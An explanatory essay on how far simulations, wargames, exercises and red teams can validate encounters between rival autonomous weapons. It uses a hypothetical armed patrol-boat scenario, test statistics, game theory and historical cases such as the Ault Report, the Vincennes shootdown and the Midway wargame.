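# Can simulation and wargaming validate interactions between adversarial autonomous systems?

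## What simulations, wargames and exercises are asked to show

Armed forces try to learn how a weapon will perform before they depend on it. They run computer models of battles, play wargames, send real units on exercises and assign some of their own people to act as the enemy. Autonomous weapons make this harder because, when two rival militaries both field them, their software may first interact in a crisis, without either side having tested its own against the other's. How much a rehearsal can establish about that interaction depends on the kind of rehearsal and on what its organisers have to assume about the other side.

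An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. People still write the criteria for choosing targets, as Paul Scharre explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, but nobody picks the particular target. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for a person to approve each engagement.

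### Two patrol boats

Suppose two navies claim the same stretch of water and each patrols it with an armed, uncrewed boat. Navy A wants to warn intruders off, so it has programmed its boat to turn towards any vessel that comes within a kilometre and track it with weapon-aiming radar. If the vessel then keeps coming at high speed and gets within 500 metres, the boat fires. Navy B is more worried about missiles, which can't hit a target closer than their minimum range, so its boat responds to weapon-aiming radar by accelerating towards the source.

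Each navy tests its boat at home. Navy A uses target vessels that turn away when warned, as most captains would. Navy B uses ships that switch on their radars but hold their fire while its boat moves in close. Both boats pass their tests and later meet in the disputed water, 900 metres apart. Navy A's boat turns and switches on its radar as a warning, Navy B's boat accelerates towards it, and at 500 metres Navy A's boat opens fire. If the gap closes at 40 knots, or about 20 metres a second, the first shot comes about 20 seconds after the warning.

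Neither boat has malfunctioned. The shooting is emergent behaviour: it arises from the interaction and appears in neither system tested alone. It is also unintended escalation, a rise in violence that no responsible commander or government chose. (Navy A did choose the firing rule, of course. It did not choose to start a fight that morning.)

The boats and their rules are invented, but Scharre thought armed autonomous patrols entirely plausible in a period of tension. A military could send an uncrewed vehicle somewhere too dangerous for a crew, and might want it to react quickly or to defend itself if the enemy jammed its radio link. He was writing about aircraft, which he contrasted with the Harpy, a munition that circles over an area and dives into any radar it finds. Nobody can recover a Harpy, so launching one is already a decision to use force. A recoverable drone may patrol before hostilities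 begin, and if it is armed and fully autonomous, its owners have potentially delegated to it the decision to start them.

Testers can miss an interaction even when they have all the facts and no enemy is involved. Scharre recounts how eight American F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line. The engineers knew the date line existed, but they had not found out in testing what their software would do there. Navy A is in a worse position because it does not know what rules Navy B has written.

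### Four ways of rehearsing the meeting

The broadest sense of "simulation" in the glossary of *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), the US Department of Defense's instruction on operational testing, includes military exercises and wargames as well as computer programs. The narrower senses are more useful here because the methods differ in who makes the decisions.

In the narrow sense, a simulation is a computer model of an encounter that runs by fixed rules. Navy A could run 100,000 approaches overnight, varying the speed, angle and sea state, and could replay any of them exactly. Code makes every decision, including those of Navy B's boat. Navy A's analysts write the code that stands in for that boat, called the opponent model, from their assumptions about how the enemy system behaves. If they assume that the boat turns away when warned, all 100,000 runs will end peacefully.

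In a wargame, players' decisions shape events and no real forces operate. An officer playing Navy B might well think of rushing the radar, which the analysts did not consider. A wargame can also cover what the two governments do after the first shot. Its weakness is that it is hard to repeat, because the same players remember the last game and different players make different choices, so a dozen games is a lot. The officer playing Navy B is also normally an officer of Navy A with beliefs about Navy B.

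A live exercise uses real boats on the water, but the "enemy" boat runs software that Navy A wrote or borrowed. The exercise includes conditions that modellers forget or get wrong, such as radar clutter from waves or a radio that drops out. Each run uses fuel, crews and range time, so there are few of them, and for safety nobody fires live rounds at the other boat.

A red team is a group assigned to act as the enemy and find ways to defeat a plan or system. It can work inside a simulation, a wargame or an exercise. Its members look for failures instead of sampling typical encounters. If they provoke an autonomous boat into shooting in nine attempts out of ten, that is a reason to fix the boat, but the result can't be used to estimate how often such boats would shoot on ordinary patrols.

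The Department of Defense also sorts tests by whether the people and the systems are real. In "live" tests, real people operate real systems. In "virtual" tests, real people operate simulated systems, and in "constructive" tests, simulated people operate simulated systems. An autonomous boat doesn't fit neatly into these categories because a program makes its decisions. Navy A can run the software it will use at sea, unchanged, inside the simulator, which no one can do with a human captain. Its side of the simulated encounter can therefore be nearly exact, at least in its decisions, and most of the guesswork is about the opponent.

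### Verification, validation and accreditation

The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines three separate checks on a model before the Pentagon relies on it. Verification determines whether the model matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how far the model and its data are "an accurate representation of the real world" for a specific intended use. Accreditation is an official certification that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

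In the patrol boat example, verification, validation and accreditation give different results. Navy A's specification says the enemy boat turns away when warned, and the simulated boat does so, so the model passes verification. But the model is invalid for setting the firing rule because it misrepresents Navy B's boat. An official might reasonably accredit it for training operators to recognise a warning manoeuvre but not for deciding when Navy A's boat may shoot.

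Someone has to judge whether the simulated enemy is realistic. In the United States, the Department of Defense instruction gives the Defense Intelligence Agency final authority over how models represent foreign forces. Intelligence officers may learn the speed of a rival's boat or the frequency of its radar by watching it. The rules in the boat's software are harder to observe, particularly those that only operate in a confrontation that has not happened yet, and the rival can change them with an update.

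The usual remedy for a doubtful model is to check it against reality. J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, wrote in the Department of Defense's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation used in Operational Test* (2016) that officials should not accredit a model until testers have rigorously compared its predictions with live data, "if possible", and found them accurate enough for the intended use and conditions. He called it "extremely dangerous" to extrapolate to conditions where the key physical effects, timelines and threat considerations differ significantly from those of the validation. He had also seen officials accredit several models after someone looked at the live and simulated data and judged them "close enough". He wanted formal statistical tests where possible.

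In December 2024 the Pentagon replaced that memo with the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual that keeps the comparison with live data at its centre. It also forbids testers to validate a model on the data they used to create, fit or train it. Where live data for a comparison are unavailable, testers may turn to substitutes such as expert review, comparison with a more detailed model, or sensitivity analysis (varying the assumptions to see how much the answer moves). In some cases, the manual warns, the lack of live data may prevent accreditation altogether. The manual was still in force in July 2026, and the two instructions in late August, according to the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* and *DoW Issuances* lists. (The department now uses that name.)

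If Navy A followed American practice, this rule would help it less than one might hope. The Department of Defense defines live data as any data collected on physical systems, whether in tests, training, experiments or combat, so a friendly boat imitating the enemy produces live data. Those data are good evidence about radar returns and turning circles, but they are no evidence about Navy B's software, because Navy A wrote the imitation. A simulation could agree closely with such an exercise even though both relied on the same mistaken assumption about the enemy.

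The manual's other methods for filling gaps don't cover the enemy's decisions either. In some cases, the Department of Defense lets testers extrapolate from conditions with live data to conditions without it, based on physical law or other well-established knowledge. This is reasonable for predicting how a hull handles in heavier seas, but no physical law connects how Navy B's boat treats a fishing vessel with how it will treat an armed rival. For weapons that must work as part of a larger group, program managers under the manual make working agreements with the owners of the outside models that their own models must connect to. Navy A couldn't expect Navy B, its adversary, to make such an agreement.

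### Why rivals cannot simply test together

Scharre gave the best-known explanation of why the gap persists. He argues that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms with one another, so each side must test against a guess at the other's, which raises the risk of an unanticipated interaction.

Scharre argues that a system whose behaviour an adversary can predict is open to "behavioural hacking", in which the adversary uses the system's predictable reactions to trick it. A navy that made its boats simple and predictable, so that the other side could guess their behaviour correctly, would run this risk. If Navy B learned that Navy A's boat always turns towards a vessel at one kilometre, it could use a cheap decoy to draw the boat onto a reef, or away from something it was guarding. Navy A therefore has a good military reason to withhold the information that would make Navy B's tests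 realistic, because the same information would help Navy B win.

Automated systems can interact faster than people can correct them, leaving a human supervisor unable to step in in time when something starts to go wrong. Scharre compares this to an inattentive driver in an autonomous car at highway speed, who has a steering wheel but is effectively a passenger. His main example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms at least worsened a sudden plunge in American share prices.

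Stock markets have outside regulators, who can impose "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too quickly. In war nobody has the authority to call a time-out, and Scharre concludes that militaries will have to build their own fail-safes. *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) also draws this contrast and calls the military version of a crash a "flash war".

Talking to the other side cannot fully replace a referee. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Scharre notes that a hotline to Washington already existed. But the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one, so the Soviets would have learned very little by asking.

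The argument applies more strongly to some weapons than to others. An attentive supervisor with a working radio link could order a boat to hold fire within twenty seconds, but not if the link is jammed or the supervisor is watching forty boats. Many engagements between missiles would be over sooner. The claim about secrecy also depends on incentives, since two navies could conceivably tell each other how their boats respond to a warning while keeping everything else secret. The argument gives good reasons to expect that testing will miss some dangerous interactions, but it does not establish whether the boats would open fire in one meeting out of ten or one in a million. Scharre would probably not object to this. He draws on Charles Perrow's "normal accident" theory, which holds that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable over a long enough time, and he adds that designers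 often cannot predict their rate accurately in advance.

### Prediction, bound and discovery

A test can support three different kinds of claim about the patrol boats. It can predict what will happen when they meet, put an upper bound on how often the worst outcome can happen, or reveal something that could happen without establishing how often.

Prediction is the most demanding use of a simulation. If Navy A had Navy B's actual software in its simulator, it could forecast the encounter fairly well, subject to the usual errors about waves and sensors. Without that software, Navy A can make only conditional forecasts, such as that its own boat will fire at 500 metres if the other boat accelerates when tracked. That forecast may be exactly right without showing whether the other boat will accelerate.

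An upper bound on the rate of shootings seems a more modest goal, and standard statistics can provide one. If *n* independent trials produce no shooting, the true rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 3,000 runs without a shooting put it under about one in 1,000. Even taken at face value, this may not be low enough. If the boats meet 1,000 times a year and the rate is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one shooting in the year is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

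The larger problem is that the bound applies only to encounters like those in the sample, all of which depend on the opponent model. The Department of Defense manual distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more runs, from systematic error, which does not. A wrong opponent model causes systematic error. Navy A could run three million encounters against a boat that always turns away and report a rate below one in a million, even though, under the rules described above, the real boats would open fire the first time they came within a kilometre of each other.

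Testers can establish some bounds on a system's behavior without predicting what the enemy will do. If Navy A fits its boat with a firing lock that only a person can release, it can test that lock at home. The result gives an upper bound on how often the boat will fire without permission, whatever Navy B's boat does, but not on how often Navy B's boat will fire.

Discovering a failure requires much less of the opponent model, which only has to behave in a way the real opponent could. A red team that tries rushing the radar once will find the fatal sequence, and Navy A can then rewrite its firing rule before anyone gets hurt. If the red team never thinks of rushing the radar, finding nothing is weak evidence of safety. The rewritten rule also makes a new system, which Navy A has to test again against its guesses about Navy B.

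## What theory says about predicting an unseen opponent

### How many clean trials are enough

The bound of 3/*n* used above comes from a short calculation. Suppose Navy A's boat has a fixed probability *p* of wrongly opening fire in any one encounter, and that the encounters are independent, so that one result carries no information about the next. The chance that *n* encounters in a row pass without a shot is then $(1-p)^n$. By convention, Navy A rules out any value of *p* that would have given its clean record less than a 5% chance of happening. The largest value it can't rule out satisfies

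$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 300 trials are clean, meaning no shots are fired, the rate of shootings is below about 1%. A single shot among the 300 raises that bound to about 1.6%, and getting it below one in a million takes roughly three million clean trials. If the boats meet 1,000 times a year and Navy A wants no more than a 1% chance of a shooting in the year, the rate has to be below one in 100,000, which takes 300,000 clean trials to show. A simulator that runs 100,000 encounters a night can do this in three nights. Simulation is attractive because the same programme at sea, at two trials a day, would take about 410 years.

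Independent trials are hard to get. Suppose Navy A's analysts write ten versions of Navy B's software and run each one 300 times with different waves. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the software, they have effectively run ten trials, not 3,000. If all ten are clean, the exact formula gives a bound of 26%. Even that bound assumes the analysts drew the ten versions at random from all the programs Navy B might have written, which nobody knows how to do.

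### Behaviour outside the tests

How far a sampling bound can mislead depends on how much of the enemy's behaviour the tests left out. Let *u* be the share of real encounters in which Navy B's boat does something that no test included. Let $r_t$ be the rate of shootings in encounters of the tested kind and $r_u$ the rate in the others. The overall rate is

$$r = (1-u)\,r_t + u\,r_u$$

Suppose Navy A has run 300 clean trials, 10% of the enemy's real behaviour lies outside them, and half of the encounters involving that behaviour go wrong. The true failure rate can then be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, nearly six times the 1% bound that Navy A would report. More trials shrink only the first term, so the rate could still be 5.0% after three million clean trials.

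I've made up the 10% and the half, of course, and the enemy's unfamiliar behaviour might turn out to be harmless.

But Navy A can't assume that. If it knows nothing about $r_u$, it has to allow for 100%. It then can't promise an overall rate below one in 1,000 unless *u* itself is below one in 1,000, which only information about Navy B can establish.

Conditions outside a test can matter this much even without an enemy. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) reports how long the launch unit for the Javelin anti-tank missile ran between mission failures. It averaged 482 hours in one reliability test, in which no troops handled it, and 32 hours in the first operational test, with typical handling by troops. Handling doesn't explain the whole spread, since an earlier test without troops gave only 63 hours. Still, anyone who relied on the 482-hour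 figure to predict the operational result would have been wrong by a factor of 15, and running the same test longer would have made them more confident in that figure.

The equation treats *u* as a fixed share, as if encounters were drawn at random, but Navy B, unlike a careless soldier, can deliberately choose behavior that causes a failure. If it learns that a certain zigzag approach makes Navy A's boat fire, and it wants an incident to complain about, it will use that approach every time. A failure that random sampling would find once in a million encounters then happens in all of them, so Navy A needs to know its worst case as well as its average.

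Roque (2018), in *Prediction in Cyber Security*, makes a related distinction between predictions that fail because the adversary reacts unexpectedly and those that fail because of buggy tools, unsound methods or the analyst's own mistakes. Navy A could fix the other three causes and still be wrong about Navy B.

### When anyone can validate a model of the enemy

*Is It You or Your Model Talking?* (1992), by the RAND analysts James Hodges and James Dewar, lists four conditions a situation must meet before anyone can validate a predictive model of it. Analysts must be able to observe and measure the situation. Its structure must stay constant over time. Its structure must also stay constant when conditions the model leaves out change. There must be ample data for testing the model's predictions. The motions of the planets meet all four conditions, but the patrol-boat encounter does badly on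 each.

Ordinary patrols don't show how Navy B's boat responds to weapon-aiming radar in a crisis. Navy A could aim such a radar at the boat in peacetime, but that might start the incident Navy A was trying to prevent, and the boat might run different software in peacetime than in a crisis.

Constancy over time fails because Navy B can update its software, and has a motive to if it suspects that Navy A has guessed the current rules. Hofmann (2015), in *Reasoning Beyond Predictive Validity*, lists deliberate counteraction against predictions as one reason social systems are hard to forecast. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, describe a military version in which each commander tries to model the battle and act on it while the other does the same, so the situation changes while both are modeling it.

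The condition about things left out of the model is easy to overlook. Navy A's simulator may leave out Navy B's alert level, or whether an admiral has just told the fleet to stop backing down. A change in either could switch the boat to a different set of rules while the sea, the speeds and the radar stay the same.

Navy A has no data on armed encounters between the two systems until the first one happens. Hofmann draws a comparison with weather forecasters, who confirm their probabilities by repeatedly making successful predictions under similar conditions. A hundred quiet meetings would give Navy A data on quiet meetings, but not on armed encounters.

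Scarce data also make it easier to choose a check that a model can't fail. The National Research Council describes how Air Force testers assessed a simulation of a weapon's effect on tanks. They checked whether the simulation had given a high probability of damage to the parts that the weapon actually damaged, but not whether it had given a low probability to the parts that survived. A simulation that predicted damage everywhere would therefore have scored well. Similarly, a model of Navy B's boat that always predicts a charge would match the record perfectly if every recorded encounter was a charge.

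Situations outside warfare can also fail these conditions. Groundwater models, for example, need inputs that scientists know only incompletely, such as how easily water passes through the rock (Oreskes 1994), although modelling an aquifer doesn't change it. Some parts of the boat encounter, such as the hull's motion and the radar echoes, do meet Hodges and Dewar's conditions. Hofmann accepts that validating such parts makes a simulated battle more plausible, but insists that it can never guarantee a correct prediction of the whole battle.

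### Uses for a model that nobody can validate

Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, thought that arguably almost all the central models in combat analysis were unvalidated and that most would stay that way, but he didn't conclude that analysts should throw them out. In one argument that he brought into policy analysis, which Hofmann retells, the analyst chooses assumptions that favour one side. If that side still fails in the model, it should do worse in reality.

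Suppose Navy A wants to know whether a human supervisor could stop its boat from shooting when a Navy B boat charges at 80 knots. At that speed the gap closes from 900 metres to 500 in about ten seconds. The analysts give the simulated supervisor one boat to watch, a perfect radio link and full attention. If supervisors need 15 seconds to understand the situation and order the boat to hold fire even under these conditions, they will also be too late with forty boats and a jammed link. The analysts can conclude this without knowing anything about Navy B's software except that its boat might charge at that speed. I find this the most convincing use of an unvalidated model, though it works only when analysts know in which direction their assumptions differ from reality.

 

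Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, argues that experiments can validate predictive models but not exploratory ones. Running an exploratory model is an experiment on the model itself. It can show where an innocent-looking assumption leads, but someone must establish by other means that the result matters in the world. Bankes also warns that modellers tend to add great detail to whatever they can model well and ignore the rest. Navy A's simulator, for example, could easily have thousands of lines of code for waves and one line for the enemy's decision to turn away.

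His remedy is to use many models instead of one. Navy A might run its boat against 200 different guesses at Navy B's software. If its boat ends up shooting in 30 of them, Navy A shouldn't conclude that the chance of a shooting is 15%, because the 200 are only the guesses its analysts thought of. Navy A can learn more from what the 30 have in common. If all of them accelerate when tracked, Navy A has found a behavior that is dangerous in combination with its firing rule, and it can try a different rule. A rule that avoids shooting against all 200 is better than one that doesn't, but Navy B's actual software may not match any of them.

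The National Research Council criticises the common practice of changing one input at a time from a central scenario, because it often misses interactions between inputs. Suppose that in the central scenario Navy A's boat warns intruders with a searchlight and Navy B's boat ignores radar. Switching Navy A's boat to weapon-aiming radar causes no trouble if Navy B's boat still ignores radar, and neither does programming Navy B's boat to charge at radar if Navy A's boat still uses its searchlight. Only a run with both changes ends in gunfire, and analysts who change one input at a time never try that run.

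Hofmann thinks simulations are most convincing when they show planners something they hadn't considered, because it is much easier to recognise a plausible course of events than to invent one. But he also sees that staff officers discard runs that look implausible, and some things that can happen in war would look implausible to them even if somebody laid them out in advance. A run showing the fatal attack, in which an enemy boat drives straight at the radar tracking it, might come up on the first night, and the officers might discard it as a programming error.

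### Games without a best player

The difficulty so far has been not knowing what Navy B has built. A separate difficulty comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Even if every test was accurate, a good record against several opponents may not carry over to the next one.

A game is non-transitive if A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Three hypothetical patrol boats could form the same cycle. A missile boat usually beats a gunboat because it can hit from beyond the range of the guns. A boat that rushes its opponent usually beats the missile boat by getting inside the missiles' minimum range. But the gunboat usually beats the rushing boat by shooting it on the way in.

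If each of these favourites wins 90% of the time, a navy that tested its gunboats only against rushers would report a 90% success rate, then lose nine in ten fights against missile boats. Giving each boat a single rating, as in chess, doesn't help. Over a full round of matches, each type wins half its fights, so all three get the same rating and every fight is predicted to be even. For fights between different types, that prediction is always wrong by 40 percentage points.

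Some contests have no such cycles. A faster boat with better sensors and longer-ranged weapons may beat an older one whatever tactics either uses, and then past results are a fair guide to future ones. But Navy A can't tell from its victories alone whether its boat is better or has only faced opponents it was suited to beat.

### Opponents that keep learning

Now suppose both navies revise their software after each season. Navy B sends rushers, so Navy A switches to gunboats. Navy B answers with missile boats, and Navy A brings back the rusher. The two might eventually settle on a stable mixture. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2013) investigated how often that happens.

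They simulated two players, Alice and Bob, each with 50 possible moves, and filled in the payoffs at random. Each player keeps a running score for every move and plays high-scoring moves more often. If $Q_i$ is Alice's score for move *i*, $x_i$ the probability that she plays it, $y_j$ the probability that Bob plays move *j*, and $\Pi_{ij}$ her payoff when those two moves meet, then

$$x_i = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k}}, \qquad Q_i^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i + \sum_j \Pi_{ij}\,y_j$$

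The number $\beta$ sets how strongly she favours the leading moves. At 0.01, the value behind the paper's main results, a move 100 points ahead of another is about 2.7 times as likely. The number $\alpha$ sets how fast she forgets. At 0 she weighs every past round equally, and at 1 she remembers only the latest. Bob learns in the same way. A third number, $\Gamma$, describes how far the players' interests conflict. At −1 the game is zero-sum, so one player gains exactly what the other loses, and at 0 their payoffs are unrelated.

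When the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly, they generally settled on fixed strategies. When the players' payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long, their strategies generally cycled or moved chaotically. In the chaotic cases, tiny differences at the start grew until future play was impossible to forecast. The most complicated chaos appeared with long memories and moderately opposed interests ($\Gamma$ about −0.6), and Galla and Farmer said they did not understand why.

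Chaos of this kind would also prevent an observer from learning Navy B's habits by watching. In the most complicated case that Galla and Farmer plotted, a move could have a probability as low as $10^{-72}$ for long periods and then suddenly become highly likely. An observer who recorded thousands of rounds in a quiet period would never see that move. Sometimes play also followed a complicated path for a long time and then suddenly settled. Where the chaos was simple, they thought a careful observer could still predict the other player from similar moments in the past. In the complicated cases, no realistic amount of data would be enough, and they conjectured that some games cannot be learned by any method.

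*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) replicated the two-player result and found that complex behaviour became more likely as the number of players rose. In games where the players' interests were aligned, the complexity took the form of many different stable outcomes, so knowing the game would not be enough to predict which one the players would reach.

These results depend on several assumptions. The payoffs are random and don't come from a real contest. The players play the same game repeatedly and learn what every move would have earned, including those they didn't make. Galla and Farmer took their learning rule from economists' experiments on people and judged their settings to be roughly within the range those experiments found. However, most of the experiments involved games with few moves.

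Chaos in learning therefore matters over the months and years in which the navies revise their programs in response to each other, but not in the twenty seconds between a warning and a shot, when both boats run fixed software. Galla and Farmer argue that one can still use the degree of conflict and the players' learning habits to estimate in advance whether play will settle or keep fluctuating. Navy A might reasonably predict that Navy B's tactics will keep changing without being able to predict what they will be next spring.

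### A guaranteed floor

Game theory also offers one real guarantee against an opponent nobody has seen. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves, each side has a strategy, usually a random mixture, that secures a certain average result whatever the other side does. This is the minimax strategy. If *A* is the table of payoffs, and *x* and *y* are the two sides' mixtures, the theorem is

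$$\max_x \min_y x^{\mathsf T} A\, y = \min_y \max_x x^{\mathsf T} A\, y = v$$

where *v* is the value of the game. The three patrol boats show how it works. The figures are Navy A's chances of winning.

| Navy A sends | Against a rusher | Against a missile boat | Against a gunboat | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rusher | 50% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Missile boat | 10% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Gunboat | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
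| One of the three at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Exploitability is how far a strategy falls below the value of the game when it faces the opponent best suited to beat it. A navy that picks its boats at random wins half its fights against any enemy, which is the value of this game. If it always sends the same boat, it wins only one fight in ten against an enemy who has worked out which. Always sending gunboats therefore has an exploitability of 40 percentage points, and the random mixture has none.

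Navy A needs no opponent model for this, and it could publish the odds as long as it kept each day's draw secret. Randomizing partly addresses Scharre's worry about enemies who exploit predictable machines. Feldman and colleagues similarly urge militaries to build diverse models for the same task, so that an enemy who captures one can't rely on knowing the rest. Commanders may dislike randomizing because they generally want to know what their own boat will do. The guarantee is also only an average, so a gunboat that the draw sends out to meet a missile boat still loses nine times in ten.

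A larger limitation is that the guarantee holds "whatever the other side does" only among the options in the table. If Navy B builds a fourth kind of boat that beats each of the three 80% of the time, Navy A's mixture wins 20% of its fights. The theorem is still true, but it applies to the game without the fourth boat. This is the same problem as the untested share *u*. The 90% figures also probably come from the simulations whose validity is in question.

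Realistic games are too big for a table. Galla and Farmer estimate that chess has roughly $10^{47}$ possible positions. For games this large, engineers approximate a minimax strategy and then search for an opponent that beats it. If they find one that wins 70% of the time in an even game, the strategy's exploitability is at least 20 percentage points. If they find none, a better search might still succeed, as it did against Go programs that outplay the best humans.

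A crisis isn't zero-sum either, because both navies would rather go home than lose their boats. Suppose each boat can press on or give way. If both give way, each navy scores 0. If only one presses on, its navy scores 1 and the other scores −1. If both press on, they fight and each navy scores −10.

Navy A can still guarantee a score of at least −1 by always giving way, but once Navy B notices, it will press on every time and take the disputed water. Navy A might instead look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. This game has three. In the first, Navy A presses on and Navy B gives way; in the second, they swap roles; and in the third, each presses on at random one time in ten. If each navy's analysts choose the equilibrium that favours their own side, both boats press on and fight. This mismatch can't happen in a zero-sum game, because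 any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. Even if both navies play the random equilibrium perfectly, they fight in one meeting out of a hundred, or about ten times a year if the boats meet 1,000 times a year.

Developers who train a boat's software on simulated duels may train it for the wrong game without noticing. If they score a win as 1 and a loss as −1 and treat the two boats alike, any result that is the same for both has to score 0, so both boats sinking scores the same as both passing peacefully. Software trained on that score might be very hard to beat in a duel but have no reason to avoid one. The developers can add a penalty for shooting, but the game is then no longer zero-sum, and the best score they can guarantee may again be the one that comes from always giving way.

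## Military tests and exercises compared with the combat that followed

Militaries have long tested weapons and rehearsed battles against imagined enemies, and occasionally a war has followed soon enough to check the results. The well-known mismatches between these results and combat have four main causes: testers left out conditions that turned out to matter, umpires overruled a result, automated systems interacted in a combination nobody had rehearsed, or nobody fixed a fault that an exercise had exposed. Some cases have more than one cause, which makes them hard to count.

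### Tests that left out real conditions

American fighters carried two main guided missiles over Vietnam, the Sparrow, which homes on radar reflections, and the Sidewinder, which homes on heat. From June 1965 to September 1968, Navy and Air Force pilots fired almost 600 air-to-air missiles and scored roughly one kill for every ten attempts. These figures come from Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), known as the Ault Report.

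Ault's team broke a Sparrow shot into steps that all have to succeed. The aircraft's fire-control system and the missile have to work, the rocket motor has to light, the crew has to use the system properly, and the fuze has to set off the warhead near the target. The team compared production tests of new missiles, practice firings by the fleet in the United States, and combat.

| Stage | New missiles in production tests | Fleet practice firings | Combat |
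|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-control system and missile both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Motor lights | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew performs correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Whole chain succeeds | 57% | 23% | 13% |

In each column, the last figure is the product of the first four. A combat forecast based on the production tests would have been too high by a factor of more than four, and one based on the fleet's practice firings by a factor of less than two. Most of the decline therefore occurred with no enemy present, when ordinary squadrons fired missiles that had been stored, transported and repaired. The remaining decline was from 23% to 13%, and crew performance accounted for the largest part of it. If crews had done as well over Vietnam as on the practice range, the combat figure would have been about 18%.

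Crews did worse in combat than in the tests for several reasons. The fighter's fire-control computer suited an attack on a bomber flying high and straight, which was in effect the designers' model of the opponent. North Vietnam flew small fighters that turned hard at low altitude, and American pilots often fired from positions where the missile could not reach its target. The American squadrons also spent much of their time bombing ground targets and had too few suitable aerial targets for practice.

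Early in the Vietnam War the Sparrow missile hit 8% of the time and the Sidewinder 16%, but newer versions hit 51% and 67% of the time in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA. Ault's review also led the Navy to found TOPGUN, its school for fighter pilots, according to War on the Rocks. So the gap between tests and combat in Vietnam can't be used as a fixed correction to other weapons' test results. An enemy can also lower a weapon's hit rate after testing, as jamming has done to some guided weapons in Ukraine.

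The missing condition may be mundane. *Enhancing Operational Realism in Test & Evaluation* (2008), by Ernest Seglie, then science adviser to the Pentagon's operational test office, gives several examples. The SINCGARS radio had no handle, so soldiers ordered to move it picked it up by the antenna, which broke, and testers had to halt the radio's first operational test. On one armed helicopter, the blast from a Hellfire missile broke the pins securing a door gun and swung the barrel through the fuselage. This came to light only in a training flight after the operational test. Both failures involved only one side's equipment, with nobody trying to defeat it.

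Testers can also give the crew too much help. The US Navy's Aegis combat system tracks aircraft around a warship and can direct missiles at them. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, the threats in Aegis's sea tests came only from a predictable area, and the crew could tell that an attack was about to begin because other aircraft left the test range. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

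Aegis had supplied correct data showing the airliner climbing, but the crew reported it descending. Their displays did not show the rate of altitude change, so operators had to compare readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a fight. The official investigators mostly blamed human error under stress, while *Machine Failing* puts more weight on the design of the displays. On either account, the tests were a poor guide to combat because the test crews knew an attack was coming and did not have to practise deciding whether there was one.

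### Results that umpires overruled

From 1 to 4 May 1942, a month before the Battle of Midway, Japanese commanders rehearsed the operation in a tabletop game aboard the battleship Yamato. In the usual story, the officer playing the Americans sank several Japanese carriers, the umpires cancelled the losses, and the Americans then sank the carriers in the battle. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (2002) called the game "eerily prescient". According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, the officer did exactly what Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander, later did.

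Rob Doane, a curator, gives a more careful version in the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). In the game, bombers from Midway's airfield found the carriers, and an umpire rolled dice that gave nine hits, enough to sink Akagi and Kaga. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, reduced the hits to three, which saved Akagi. Kaga still counted as sunk in that game but reappeared in a later one about the next operation.

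Doane thinks Ugaki's ruling was reasonable. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers but hit nothing, because high-altitude bombers could not hit a ship manoeuvring at speed. Dive bombers from the American carriers did the damage. The game therefore correctly predicted two of the carriers that would be hit, but not which aircraft would hit them. An admiral who trusted the result would have worried about Midway's airfield instead of the American carriers.

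The story also depends on a single witness, Mitsuo Fuchida, and no records of the game survive. Fuchida commanded Akagi's air group and co-wrote a book about the battle in 1951 for Japanese readers disillusioned with their wartime leaders. Historians have caught him in other errors. For example, he wrote that Japanese aircraft were minutes from launching when the American dive bombers arrived, but official records show that the Japanese aircraft were still in their hangars.

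Fuchida may still be right that Ugaki often set aside rulings so that the plan could proceed. If so, the Japanese lost a chance to learn from the game, even if the dice rolls were useless as predictions. A game in which two carriers sink gives planners a reason to work out what they would do next, however unlikely the roll.

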